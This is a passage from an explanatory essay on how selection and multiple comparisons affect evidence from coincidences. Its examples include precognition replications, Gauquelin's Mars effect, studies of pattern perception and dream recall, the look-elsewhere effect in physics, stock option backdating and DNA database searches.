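Ten laboratories collected data from 2,115 participants, who guessed correctly in 49.89% of the 37,836 trials. Bem had reported a rate of 53.1% from 1,560 trials. All four tests favoured chance at the first analysis, so data collection stopped. The estimated range for the true rate was 49.1% to 50.7%, which excludes an effect as large as Bem's but not a very small one. If the true rate were 50.2%, this design would wrongly favour chance more than half the time.

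Most of the laboratory leaders scored near the bottom of a scale of paranormal belief, so someone could still blame the result on their scepticism. But the leader in Padua, whose laboratory tested 291 people, scored 23 out of 36. The supporters of precognition on the panel had also approved the protocol before they knew the result, which makes it harder for them to object afterwards.

After publication, James Kennedy, an outside researcher experienced in auditing clinical trials, found that even this project had departed from its protocol in several ways. In an August 2023 correction, Kekecs and colleagues acknowledged that the system for tracking software changes had not worked as promised, that the server had overwritten its access logs, and that the computing auditor had published with the head of one of the laboratories. Experimenters had also restarted at least five sessions. These problems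 were unlikely to matter for a null result, but if the project had found precognition, critics could reasonably have asked whether someone had tampered with the software.

A further series of studies used the same procedures on a larger scale. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, tested 26,483 participants in three studies. The first found no precognition, but an exploratory analysis suggested that people guessed slightly worse than chance, at 49.48%. The team therefore preregistered a test of that unexpected result:

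| Study | Trials | Correct guesses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, exploratory | 37,836 | 49.48% | |
| 2, preregistered | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.013 |
| 3, preregistered | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.496 |

Even a preregistered test can give a false positive. If the team had stopped after the second study, a large preregistered experiment would have appeared to confirm their odd finding. The third study did not replicate it, and together the two preregistered studies give about 49.9% correct guesses, only one standard error below 50%.

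Walleczek and colleagues also looked for faults in the equipment. In some sessions they replaced the participants with a random number generator, because a score above or below chance would then point to a fault in the procedure. Repeating an experiment on new people cannot reveal such a fault if every laboratory uses the same software.

### The Mars effect

An older dispute, about planets and athletes, was much harder to settle because the supply of sports champions is limited, whereas psychologists can recruit new volunteers for a guessing experiment whenever they like. In 1955 the French psychologist Michel Gauquelin reported that outstanding athletes were born unusually often when Mars had just risen or had just passed its highest point in the sky. He divided the planet's daily path into 12 sectors, and these two became known as the key sectors. About 17% of ordinary births fall in them,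 compared with nearly 22% (452 of 2,088) among the champions he eventually collected.

Gauquelin also linked Saturn with scientists, Jupiter with actors and the Moon with writers. He could use the Sun, the Moon and the eight planets then recognised besides Earth, and he studied about ten professions. The 12 sectors of the sky make 66 possible pairs, so there were about 6,600 combinations of a celestial body, a profession and two sectors. That count excludes patterns with unusually few births in certain sectors, as well as his other divisions of the sky into 18 and 36 parts.

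A search this wide would produce plenty of impressive results by chance, but probably not this one. Chance would put 452 or more of 2,088 births in two given sectors roughly once in 10 million times. Multiplying by 6,600 still gives only about 1 in 1,500. In any case, a test on new athletes would need no such correction. Sceptics in three countries did so, and an American group also checked his estimate for ordinary births:

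| Test | Champions | Champions born in key sectors | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian committee, published in 1976 | 535 | 22% | 17% |
| American check of ordinary births, 1977 | 303, from Gauquelin's collection | 22% | 16–17% |
| American athletes, 1979 | 408 | 13.5% | 17% |
| French committee, 1996 | 1,066 | Just under 19% | About 18% |

The Belgian result supported Gauquelin, and chance alone would produce one as strong only about once in 650 such tests. The Comité Para, a group of sceptical scientists, withheld it for years, then argued that Gauquelin had miscalculated the expected rate because births are not spread evenly over the day. Gauquelin himself had gathered most of the data, so the test was less independent than it appeared.

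The American statistician Marvin Zelen proposed checking the expected rate against ordinary births. Gauquelin compared 303 of his champions with 16,756 other people born at about the same times and places. The other people's births matched his expected rate, so the Belgian objection was wrong. But the comparison could not show whether he had chosen his champions fairly, because they came from his own collection.

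Zelen and two colleagues, the philosopher Paul Kurtz and the astronomer George Abell, removed nine women from the sample, divided the champions by region and argued that the excess came mainly from Paris. They had not mentioned these divisions when they proposed the test. Dividing a sample usually makes any effect less significant, because each part is smaller, so this was a form of p-hacking in the sceptics' favour. Dennis Rawlins, an astronomer who did not believe in the Mars effect either, publicly accused them of covering up a defeat. In 1983 Zelen, Kurtz and Abell conceded that Gauquelin had properly allowed for the uneven spread of births.

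### Who counts as a champion

The American athletes gave the opposite result, with fewer births in the key sectors than expected. Gauquelin complained that Kurtz, Zelen and Abell had included too many second-rate athletes. The three researchers had collected the names in three batches, and the proportion born in the key sectors fell from about 20% in the first to 12% in the second and 7% in the third. Gauquelin would have expected this decline if the best-known athletes came first.

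However, his objection does not fully explain the figures. Adding ordinary athletes could dilute a real effect and lower the rate to 17%, but not to 13.5%. A shortfall at least that large happens by chance about once in 40 samples of this size. Either the sceptics were lucky, or something about their selection favoured them. They could have avoided the argument by naming the reference books and minimum achievements beforehand, and by having someone who knew nothing about the planets apply those rules.

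The French committee came closer to this. It agreed on a protocol with Gauquelin in 1982 but did not publish its full report until 1996, five years after his death. Its result was close to the expected rate. If the true rate had been 22%, a sample of 1,066 would have come out below 19% only about 1 time in 100. The committee also reported that Gauquelin had suggested adding some athletes and removing others, in ways that tended to favour the effect. It concluded that biased selection had produced the original finding.

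This kind of selection could have produced Gauquelin's exact result without any invented data. Suppose he had started with 2,632 athletes, 17% of them born in the key sectors. If he had then excluded 544 athletes born outside those sectors because he judged them not quite good enough, 452 of the remaining 2,088 would have been born in the key sectors. As with the rabbis' names in the Bible code, each decision could have looked reasonable on its own.

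The German psychologist Suitbert Ertel later examined Gauquelin's files and found that the athletes Gauquelin had left out were born in the key sectors less often than those he had published. Ertel still believed in the Mars effect. He measured fame by counting how many reference books mentioned each athlete, and reported that the proportion of births in the key sectors rose with fame. This method was more objective than personal judgement, but it still required choosing which books to count, and critics argued that different choices weakened the trend.

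A preregistered list of athletes would prevent these disputes, but not errors in the birth times. When most of the champions were born, parents commonly reported the time of birth to the registrar themselves. Geoffrey Dean, an Australian researcher and critic of astrology, suggested that some parents adjusted it to suit popular beliefs about lucky hours and planets. The excess in Gauquelin's collection was only about 93 births, or one in 22, so very few parents would have needed to do this. There is little direct evidence that parents changed birth times to suit Mars in particular. But if they did, a researcher who drew new names from the same registers would find the same false effect.

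If the effect disappeared in more recent births, whose times hospital staff record, that would fit Dean's explanation. But Gauquelin would also have expected the effect to weaken, because he believed that the planets influenced only natural births, and doctors now induce many deliveries or perform them by surgery. A useful test would therefore need reliable hospital times for natural births and a list of champions that neither side could change after seeing where Mars had been.

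## Why people overlook the selection

Most people judge coincidences without anything like the list of names that Gauquelin and his critics could argue over. Psychologists have suggested three reasons why people rarely allow for selection. People expect random events to be more evenly spread than they are, so they underestimate how often chance produces a pattern. They remember hits better than misses. They also judge their own coincidences by the exact details and forget the other matches that would have impressed them just as much.

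### What random sequences look like

When people make up a series of coin tosses, they typically switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, while a fair coin switches 50% of the time on average. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of a run of at least six heads or six tails is about 81%, but in sequences that switch 60% of the time it is only 46%. Someone who expects the higher rate of switching may therefore find a fair coin's long runs suspicious.

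Blackmore (1992), in *Psychic Experiences*, compared such mistakes to visual illusions. She suggested that people who underestimate chance look for a cause where none is needed, and may settle on a paranormal one if they find no other. In one of her experiments, people played a coin-tossing game and estimated how many of 20 tosses they would get right by chance. Believers in the paranormal said 7.9 on average and disbelievers 9.6. The correct answer is 10, so an ordinary score would have looked like a small success to the believers.

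Other comparisons of believers and disbelievers gave mixed results. In 1990, Peter Brugger's team found that believers avoided repetition more than disbelievers did when making up random sequences. Blackmore's group found no such difference among 120 students. Blackmore pointed out that Brugger's team had set the pace with a metronome, which may have left people less time to correct their first impulse. According to *Coincidences* (Johansen and Osman, 2015), a large survey that Blackmore published in 1997 found that believers estimated probabilities as accurately as other people. Misjudging randomness is common, but it is less clear that believers do it more.

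### Coin tosses, paintings and conspiracy theories

Illusory pattern perception means seeing a meaningful pattern in randomly generated material. *Connecting the dots* (van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2017) reports five online studies of how it relates to belief in conspiracy theories and the supernatural.

In Study 1, 264 Americans looked at ten random sequences of ten coin tosses and rated how random or "determined" each one seemed. The first sequence happened to be symmetrical, with six heads in a row. The participants also rated well-known conspiracy theories, a fictitious one about the drink Red Bull, and supernatural claims such as mind-reading. Study 2 used the same coin tosses, and Study 3 used paintings. The table shows how strongly people's ratings of patterns correlated with their beliefs, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

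| Where people rated patterns | Well-known conspiracy theories | Fictitious conspiracy theory | Supernatural beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses, Study 1 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Coin tosses, Study 2 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Jackson Pollock's paintings, Study 3 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Victor Vasarely's paintings, Study 3 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.31 |

These correlations are moderate. The largest is 0.44, so differences in pattern perception account for about 19% (0.44 squared) of the variation in belief in the fictitious theory.

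In Study 2, the researchers tried to change how many patterns people saw. Before guessing the next toss in each sequence, half the participants read an instruction to look for a pattern and use their intuition. The others read that the sequences were random and that each toss had a 50% chance of being heads. Those told to look for patterns saw more of them, with an average rating of 4.03 out of 7 compared with 3.32. But their conspiracy and supernatural beliefs were no stronger than the other group's.

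Van Prooijen and colleagues then calculated an indirect effect by multiplying the instruction's effect on pattern perception by the association between pattern perception and belief. The indirect effect was significant for all three kinds of belief. However, the association is only a correlation, so the product could be above zero even if seeing more patterns did nothing to people's beliefs. The lack of a direct effect doesn't refute the theory either. The calculated indirect effect would raise beliefs by only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. A study would need around 2,000 people to detect such a small difference reliably, and only about 180 people provided usable data in this one.

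Study 3 tested whether believers see more patterns of every kind or only more patterns that are not there. Some of the 214 participants rated Vasarely's paintings, which have a regular geometric structure, and others rated Pollock's, which look like random drips and strokes. Seeing patterns in Pollock's paintings was associated with stronger belief, but seeing them in Vasarely's was not.

Careless answers could explain part of this result. People who click without looking tend to give middling ratings, which are too high for patterns in Pollock and too low for patterns in Vasarely. Their ratings would also be too high for supernatural beliefs, which averaged only 2.1 out of 5. A few careless people could therefore make supernatural belief correlate positively with seeing patterns in Pollock and negatively with seeing them in Vasarely, as the study found.

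People who answer carelessly would also claim to know paintings they had never seen. Supernatural belief did indeed correlate with ratings of familiarity at 0.56, more strongly than with any rating of patterns. Van Prooijen and colleagues suggested a different explanation, that believers may overestimate their knowledge. Careless answers explain the conspiracy results less well, because average belief in conspiracy theories was close to the middle of the scale.

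In 2015, Sebastian Dieguez, Pascal Wagner-Egger and Nicolas Gauvrit found no relationship between conspiracy beliefs and how people judged the randomness of strings of 12 outcomes. Van Prooijen and colleagues objected that Dieguez's team had chosen the strings to vary in complexity instead of generating them randomly. Some were very unlikely to arise by chance, such as the same outcome 12 times, which a fair coin produces only once in 2,048 attempts on average. Suspecting a pattern in such a string is good judgment, so combining these strings with ordinary ones could have hidden a relationship.

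Van Prooijen and colleagues also noted that at least two of the three earlier studies used undergraduates, and that links between probability errors and paranormal belief often disappear in university samples. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the null result, so they needed a separate test.

### Poor discrimination or a readiness to say "pattern"

Someone who sees a face in random noise may be bad at telling faces from noise or quick to say "face" when in doubt. Ratings of random material alone cannot show which is true. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, separated the two explanations by showing people both real patterns and noise.

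Each of their 723 participants judged 200 noisy images. Half the participants looked for faces and half for houses. A "yes" counted as a hit if the image contained one and as a false alarm if it did not. Signal detection theory combines the rates of hits and false alarms into two measures:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The measure d′ shows how well someone tells signal from noise, and c is negative for people who readily say "yes". If one person has 80% hits and 20% false alarms, and another has 90% hits and 34% false alarms, both have a d′ of about 1.7, so they discriminate about equally well. But c is 0 for the first person and −0.43 for the second, who is readier to say "yes".

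People with stronger paranormal beliefs had slightly lower sensitivity (d′) and a slightly lower response criterion (c). They made more false alarms without detecting more of the real faces and houses, so they were not just saying "yes" more often to everything. They were also more confident than others when they mistook pure noise for a face or house. Blackmore had reported a somewhat different result in an experiment with 50 people and briefly flashed shapes. Believers made more wrong guesses but identified as many shapes correctly as others did, which she took to mean that they had a lower threshold, not poorer perception.

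The effects in Müller and Hartmann's study were very small. A one-standard-deviation increase in paranormal belief raised the odds of a false alarm by about 10%, enough to raise a false-alarm rate of 22% to just under 24%. The same increase lowered d′ by 0.03, while looking for houses instead of faces lowered it by 0.37.

The link was even weaker for conspiracy beliefs. Neither a general conspiracy mentality nor belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories was significantly related to false alarms overall. A relationship appeared only when people knew that 75% of the images contained a face or house. In that condition, each person saw only 25 images of pure noise.

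Müller and Hartmann did not preregister the study, and their main table contains 27 tests of belief. Six were significant at the 0.05 level, compared with one or two expected by chance. A Bonferroni correction for all 27 would leave only the two results about conspiracy beliefs and the share of real images. That correction is strict because the tests overlap, and the researchers had predicted that paranormal believers would make more false alarms. They had not predicted the result for the 75% condition, so it needs replication. For conspiracy beliefs in general, their data are closer to the null result of 2015 than to the correlations of about 0.4 in van Prooijen and colleagues' first study.

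### Remembering the dreams that came true

Even someone who understood randomness perfectly would overestimate the significance of a coincidence if they forgot the times when nothing matched. Watt, Ashley and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences*, tested for such forgetting with a fictional student's diary from a 1993 study by Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich. The diary described eight dreams, four of which came true, and the events of the following days. For example, after an ominous dream of failure, the student might ask a man for a date, and he might refuse or accept.

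The 85 participants read the diary, spent five minutes on a word task and then wrote down the dreams and related events they could remember. On average, they recalled 2.09 of the four matches and 0.86 of the four mismatches. At those rates, if half of a person's dreams came true, 71% of the dreams they remembered would be ones that came true.

Belief in precognition made no significant difference to what people recalled. Those who believed most strongly recalled 2.07 matches and 0.82 mismatches, and those who believed least recalled 2.00 and 0.89. Selective memory might therefore explain why so many people have a story about a dream that came true, but not why only some of them take it as precognition.

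This bias alone is too small to explain why people overlook the misses in a typical life. If 2 dreams in 500 match later events, someone with the same recall rates would remember one match and about 107 mismatches. But the experiment made the misses unusually easy to remember, because an event clearly contradicted each one. After most real dreams, nothing happens to bring them back to mind.

Writing dreams down before the events solves the memory problem. Watt and colleagues describe three series of dream records that the psychical researcher Theodore Besterman reported in 1933. Of the 430 dreams, 18 (about 4%) later seemed to match an event. Four of those 18 came from just 17 dreams by J. W. Dunne, who had written a popular book about dreaming of the future. The 4% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often dreams match unrelated events.

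In a second experiment, Watt and colleagues randomly paired extracts from dream diaries with old BBC news stories and gave 50 students three minutes per pair to find connections. The students found an average of 11.1 connections in four pairs, or nearly three per pair. Most of these were presumably weaker than the matches people report as precognition, but they show how easily people find something in common between two unrelated texts.

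Students who believed in precognitive dreams found more connections. The correlation was 0.34, but with only 50 people, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.57. A second task, in which students linked two unrelated words with a third, showed no relationship with belief. Watt and colleagues suggested that sceptics may have the opposite bias and miss matches that do occur. If so, the difference between the groups would not show which group judged correctly.

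### One's own coincidences

People seem to allow for selection fairly well when a coincidence happens to someone else. Earlier research had found that readers were not very surprised by other people's coincidence stories, apparently because they saw each one as one of many events that could have happened. But people had seemed more surprised by their own coincidences, and Falk (1989) explored this egocentric bias experimentally in *Judgment of coincidences*. Summarising research by Falk and others, Johansen and Osman write that people judge their own coincidences to be more surprising and less likely than similar ones that happen to others.

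Blackmore adds that Falk and her collaborators found coincidences more surprising when the story included specific but unnecessary details. Someone who meets an old schoolfriend at a railway station will remember that it was on platform 4 at a quarter past six. If the meeting could have happened on any of the station's ten platforms and in any of ten quarter-hours, including both details makes the event 100 times less probable. But any of the 100 combinations would have been equally surprising, so the details should not affect the calculation. The person who was there knows many more such details than someone who only hears the story.

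It is partly reasonable for people to find their own coincidences more surprising than other people's. Newspapers pick coincidences from a great many lives, so a reported one means very little. Someone who experiences a coincidence has not picked it from other people's lives and so has more reason to be surprised, but should still allow for the other striking things that could have happened instead. Falk's finding is therefore evidence of a mistake only if people are more surprised by their own coincidences than this difference in selection justifies.

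People sometimes imagine extra tries unprompted. Oppenheimer and Monin (2009), in *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, found that people think an event that seems rare comes from a longer sequence than one that seems common. They call this a fallacy because seeing a streak at an arbitrary moment gives no evidence of how long the game has been going on. But if people hear about the streak only because it happened, a long sequence is more likely. So people can consider how many tries were behind an event, though they may not do so when the event is a dream or a phone call rather than a gamble.

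### Noticing coincidences as a way of learning

Johansen and Osman argue that anyone who learns about causes has to notice events that occur together more often than expected, and that some of these events will turn out to be unrelated. They therefore object to treating coincidences mainly as evidence of irrationality. In their account, a person notices a surprising repetition, searches for a possible cause, and then decides whether the repetition has a cause or is a coincidence. If the person finds nothing more plausible than chance, they may call it a coincidence or keep looking.

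One example is a plate that shatters in a kitchen shortly before a loud bang outside. Nobody would find this remarkable on an artillery range, where bangs are common. If the bang came first, it could have startled someone into dropping the plate. The two events seem like a coincidence only when both are rare and neither could have caused the other.

In *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, Johansen and Osman (2020) studied coincidences that people had recorded in diaries. They concluded that a sense of coincidence signals that an unknown cause may be at work. Their approach builds on a model by Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, which weighs the evidence for a cause against its prior odds. They contrast the mistake of believing in a cause that does not exist with that of dismissing one that does. They recommend the attitude of a "curious enquirer", who is slower than believers or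 sceptics to reach a verdict.

Checking coincidences can be worthwhile even if nearly all the checks find nothing. If checking a possible cause takes an hour and finding a real one saves 500 hours, it is worth checking any coincidence with more than a 1 in 500 chance of having a real cause. But a 1 in 500 chance doesn't justify believing that the cause is real. People who ignore the other matches they would have noticed underestimate how likely a coincidence was to occur by chance. They will then start too many searches and be too impressed when a search finds no ordinary cause.

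Johansen and Osman say they differ from earlier psychologists in emphasis, not content. Blackmore, like them, had described psychic experiences as a drawback of a generally effective way of thinking. She thought true sceptics should change their threshold to suit the circumstances.

### Which comes first, the pattern or the belief?

If seeing patterns correlates with holding a belief, the patterns may encourage the belief, the belief may encourage people to see patterns, or something else may affect both. Van Prooijen and colleagues' last two studies suggest that belief has some influence on perception.

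In Study 4, 401 people read a blog post supposedly written by a believer in the paranormal, a conspiracy theorist or a sceptic, and then rated coin tosses. The average ratings were 2.62, 2.74 and 2.48 out of 7, so any effect of the posts was slight. In Study 5, people read an article that either supported or rejected conspiracy theories about American surveillance and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those who read the supportive article saw more patterns in world events (an average of 4.73 compared with 4.36) and believed more in unrelated conspiracy theories. The two groups did not differ significantly in their supernatural beliefs or their belief in the fictitious Red Bull conspiracy.

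The measure of seeing patterns in world events is open to question because it included the statement that many things that happen in the world are no coincidence. Someone who has just read an argument for a conspiracy might agree with that without having become more likely to see patterns in random material.

Similar overlap affects research on how often people experience coincidences. Johansen and Osman point out that some paranormal belief questionnaires include questions about experiences that are themselves coincidences, which makes a correlation almost inevitable. A survey described in *One person's amazing coincidence can make another person yawn*, a post on the psychologist David Marks's blog, found a correlation of 0.72 between paranormal belief and positive attitudes to coincidences. The attitude questions included whether coincidences ever mean anything, which is close to asking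 about paranormal belief itself. *Creative, yet not unique* (2022) reports a much weaker association, 0.26 after allowing for gender, between paranormal belief and experiencing meaningful coincidences in daily life.

Education probably does not explain the small link between paranormal belief and seeing faces in noise. In Müller and Hartmann's sample, more educated people held weaker paranormal and conspiracy beliefs, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.31, but education had no significant relationship with false alarms or with d′. A preference for intuitive over analytical thinking could still affect both belief and pattern perception. To show that pattern perception causes belief, researchers would have to change perception and then find a change in belief, which Study 2 failed to do.

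### Whether explaining chance changes beliefs

Study 2 is also a small test of whether explaining randomness weakens these beliefs, because half the participants read an accurate explanation of random sequences just before rating their beliefs. They saw fewer patterns than the people told to look for them, but their beliefs were no weaker. Since everyone received one instruction or the other, the study cannot show whether the explanation reduced pattern perception or the search increased it. The explanation was only one short paragraph about coins, so the result is weak evidence about what a full course on probability might do.

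Two findings also give reason to doubt that general lessons about probability would be enough. In Blackmore's 1997 survey, believers already estimated probabilities as well as other people did. And knowing that a process is random may not stop people from expecting success to continue. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025) reports that the better people have done at predicting such events, the better they expect to do.

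Believers can use a base rate when someone gives them one. Before the second set of images, Müller and Hartmann told participants that either one in four or three in four would contain a face or house. Participants were more willing to say "yes" when told the higher figure, and those with strong paranormal or conspiracy beliefs adjusted as much as everyone else. Nobody supplies the base rate for an everyday coincidence, so it may help more to show people how many apparent premonitions chance should produce in a country each day than to teach them about coin tosses. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to receive such an estimate, a general lesson on probability or an unrelated text, and measuring their beliefs again some weeks later.

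## When a selected coincidence is still evidence

Someone who dismissed every selected coincidence would miss real causes and real plots. In the United States, a series of suspiciously lucky dates exposed a form of cheating that had gone on for years.

American companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which let them buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant. The lower the price that day, the more the options are worth. In 2005 the finance professor Erik Lie published a study of thousands of grants and found that share prices tended to fall just before them and rise just after. The following year, two Wall Street Journal reporters calculated how likely individual executives were to have received such well-timed grants by chance. A former chief executive of Affiliated Computer Services had received six grants, all just before sharp rises in the share price. The reporters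 put the probability of this happening by chance at about 1 in 300 billion.

They had gone looking for lucky executives, so the figure needs correcting. But even among 100,000 executives, the chance of finding one such record by luck would be only about 1 in 3 million. The alternative explanation was also quite plausible, because a company could look back for a day with a low share price and write that date on the documents. An internal investigation later found that managers had chosen grant dates with hindsight, and two senior executives resigned.

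### Selection in Bayes' rule

The stock options remained suspicious because backdating predicts one particular pattern, a grant on a day when the stock price was low. Many other hypotheses would have fitted a wide variety of matches, so under Bayes' rule any single match supports them less.

Suppose that a hypothesis would have been equally well served by any of K different matches, and that each has probability p of occurring by chance. If the hypothesis predicts one match but gives no reason to expect any in particular, each has a probability of 1/K. If it might produce no match at all, the probability is lower. So for the match that turned up:

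likelihood ratio ≤ (1/K) / p = 1/(Kp)

In the coincidence between the Great Pyramid and the speed of light, the probability of a given match by chance (p) was about 1 in 87,000, and Scott Alexander's list gave 3,072 possible matches (K). The expected number of chance matches is therefore Kp, or about 0.035. The likelihood ratio is at most one divided by that number, which is about 28 rather than 87,000.

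Even the ratio of 28 holds only if alien builders were certain to encode a message. If there were only a 1% chance that they would, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. That 1% chance contributes 1% of 28, or 0.28. The other 99% contributes 0.99, because aliens who left no message would be as likely as the Egyptians to produce the match by chance.

### Hypotheses made to fit

A believer might reply with a more specific hypothesis, that the aliens meant to encode the speed of light, in metres per second, in the latitude of the Great Pyramid. Under that hypothesis, the match was certain, so the likelihood ratio is 87,000 after all.

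But this is only one of 3,072 equally plausible messages, so its prior odds are 3,072 times lower. Someone who puts the odds against any alien message at a million to one should put the odds against this one at about three billion to one. The likelihood ratio of 87,000 reduces those to about 35,000 to one against. The general hypothesis, with its likelihood ratio of 28, ends at about the same odds. Making the hypothesis more specific raises the likelihood ratio but lowers the prior odds by about the same factor, so the final odds barely change.

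A specific hypothesis avoids the look-elsewhere penalty only if there was a good reason to favour it before anyone saw the match. This is why the imaginary case of Isaac Newton's birthplace, in *The Math of Suspicious Coincidences*, would be much harder to dismiss than the pyramid. If 36 other matches would have been about as good, and each of the 37 had a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring by coincidence, the likelihood ratio could be as high as about 2,700.

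The essay then supposes that the latitude of Newton's place of death also matches the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface, to four figures. It puts the probability of both matches at about one in a billion, before a small allowance for choices such as swapping the places of birth and death. Even with 1,000 ways to make such a pair, the likelihood ratio could reach a million. The second match is such strong evidence because the first leaves little choice about what to check next. A second oddity from a long list like Loeb's would be weaker evidence, because almost any feature of the comet could have been chosen.

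### The same penalty in physics

A new particle could have any mass within a range, so physicists cannot simply count K. Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, showed how to measure it instead. They started from the Bayes factor, which averages over all the masses the particle might have:

Bayes factor ≈ likelihood ratio at the peak × (posterior volume / prior volume)

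The prior volume is the range of values that seemed possible before the search. The posterior volume is the much narrower range that is still consistent with the data once they show a peak. The number of posterior volumes that fit inside the prior volume corresponds to K, and Bayer and Seljak identify it with the trial factor. They also list the search for hidden prophecies in religious texts among the activities that need such a correction.

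In one simulation, a real signal lay at position 500 in a range from 0 to 1,000. The data were about 150 times more probable with a signal there than with none, but noise had made other peaks across the range, some of them higher. If the data had located the real peak to within one part in 1,000, the Bayes factor would have been about 0.15, which counts against a signal. The strict correction is justified because noise had produced equally good peaks, but it can hide a real effect until more data arrive.

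A stronger signal locates the position more precisely, which makes the posterior volume smaller and the trial factor larger. The trial factor in Gross and Vitells's correction also grows with signal strength, but their correction usually needs a few simulations, while Bayer and Seljak's method needs only the data.

Using the reciprocal of a p-value as a likelihood ratio overstates the evidence, even when the p-value is global, because a p-value covers all the results more extreme than the one observed, which are less probable. Bayer and Seljak's conversion divides that reciprocal by roughly the square of the local significance to get the Bayes factor. A bump with a local significance of 5σ and a global p-value of 0.000049 therefore has a Bayes factor of about 800, while the reciprocal alone would give about 20,000.

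That conversion depends on how strong a signal physicists expected. Bayer and Seljak base the expected range on the strength they measured. They acknowledge that a strict Bayesian might object to a prior that depends on the data, but defend it as the narrowest range that still allows the observed signal. A wider range would lower the Bayes factor further.

### Coincidences that suggest more than they prove

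*From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to what someone currently believes, but not strongly enough to overcome the alternative's low prior odds. A likelihood ratio of 28 in favour of the aliens, for example, is far too small to make them believable.

Suppose the odds are 999 to 1 that a coin is fair rather than two-headed. Five heads in a row are 32 times as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, which still leaves odds of about 31 to 1 that the coin is fair. Most people would call the five heads a coincidence. Ten heads bring the odds to about even, and fifteen make it about 33 to 1 that the coin has two heads.

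The definition also explains why some results seem more surprising than others that are just as improbable. A fair coin is as likely to produce five heads in a row as heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, but only the first sequence is much more probable under an alternative that people take seriously. In an earlier paper, *Randomness and Coincidences* (2001), Griffiths and Tenenbaum argued that people's intuitions about chance make more sense as judgments of what process produced the data than as judgments of how probable the data were.

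In one of the 2007 experiments, participants read about tests with 100 trials each. Some read about drugs meant to change the sex of baby rats, and others about people who claimed to influence coin tosses with their minds. They judged whether various numbers of male rats or heads were a coincidence or evidence of an effect. People needed a more extreme number to accept it as evidence that a mind had influenced the coins than as evidence that a drug had worked.

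This follows from Bayes' rule. If every degree of bias is equally likely beforehand, 70 heads out of 100 are about 430 times more probable with a biased process than with a fair one. Evidence of that strength would change odds of 10 to 1 against a drug working to 43 to 1 in favour, while odds of a million to 1 against a psychic power would still be more than 2,000 to 1 against.

In other experiments, people rated how big a coincidence it was when birthdays or points on a map fell close together. Their ratings closely followed the strength of the evidence for a common cause. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people judge the strength of coincidences well, but draw irrational conclusions when they overestimate how plausible new causes are.

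This seems right for the situations the researchers tested, but they chose the data, so the participants had no search to allow for. Someone who notices a coincidence in daily life has to work out the likelihood ratio without knowing K. People could be good at judging evidence in an experiment and still overestimate evidence they have selected themselves.

### The dispute over DNA databases

When police compare DNA from a crime scene with a database, they know how many people they have checked. Even so, statisticians argued for years about whether such a search makes a match weaker or stronger evidence.

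In about 1999, DNA from a crime scene in Bolton, near Manchester, matched one man in Britain's national database of about 660,000 people at all six loci, the places on the DNA that the test examined. The chance that an unrelated person would match was 1 in 37 million, and police arrested him. Prosecutors thought the figure low and asked for a test of ten loci, which ruled him out. Angela Flower, who reviewed possible miscarriages of justice in Britain, described the case to the US National Commission on the Future of DNA Evidence (2000). MIT Technology Review's *Crime Genes* (2000) adds that the man had a string of alibis.

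In 1992 the US National Research Council recommended that when a DNA database search identifies a suspect, courts hear only about extra loci tested afterward, because the original ones had been used to select the suspect. Its second report, in 1996, recommended multiplying the match probability p by the number of people in the database, N. The Danish statistician Anders Stockmarr defended this approach in 1999. He argued that nobody could have named the suspect before the search, so the hypothesis that the suspect left the DNA came from the data. Stockmarr instead tested the hypothesis that the source is somewhere in the database, which anyone could have stated beforehand. A single match then has a likelihood ratio of 1/(Np).

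Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, had argued that a search slightly strengthens the evidence against the matching person, because it rules out everyone else in the database. They imagined a database of everyone on Earth, where a single match would identify the source for certain, but multiplying p by N would make the match worthless. Multiplying by N would also let a defence lawyer demand a database search after an ordinary match, then argue that finding nobody else had weakened the case. Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, said that Stockmarr and the council were wrong.

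The two sides were answering different questions. Suppose that any of 40 million people could equally well have left the DNA in Bolton. Then the figures are:

| Question | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this man leave the DNA? | 1 to 40 million | 37.6 million | 0.94 to 1 |
| Did someone in the database leave it? | 1 to 60 | 56 | 0.94 to 1 |

The likelihood ratios differ by a factor of about 670,000, but the prior odds differ by the same factor in the opposite direction. The posterior odds have to agree, because once everyone else in the database is ruled out, the two questions have the same answer. *Forensic identification* (2012) gives a formula that avoids choosing between them:

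posterior odds = (1/p) × P(this person is the source) / P(the source is outside the database)

Both probabilities on the right are from before the search. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) explains that the smaller ratio can be misleading because it is based on the fact that exactly one person matched but not on who that person was.

On these assumptions, it was roughly a toss-up whether the man in Bolton was the source, despite the figure of 1 in 37 million. The assumptions are too favourable to him, since the database contained people who had been arrested before, and who were therefore more likely than average to leave DNA at crime scenes. If half of all such samples came from people in the database, the posterior odds that he was the source would be 56 to 1 in favour. But about 18 of every 1,000 samples from people outside the database would still match someone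 in it by chance.

*DNA database matches* (2020) accepts that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent and recommends choosing the ratio that suits the question and is closer to the posterior odds. This is sensible because a jury that hears "37 million" will probably not divide it by the number of other people who could have left the DNA. If the prior odds that the source is in the database are about even, "56" is much less likely to mislead.

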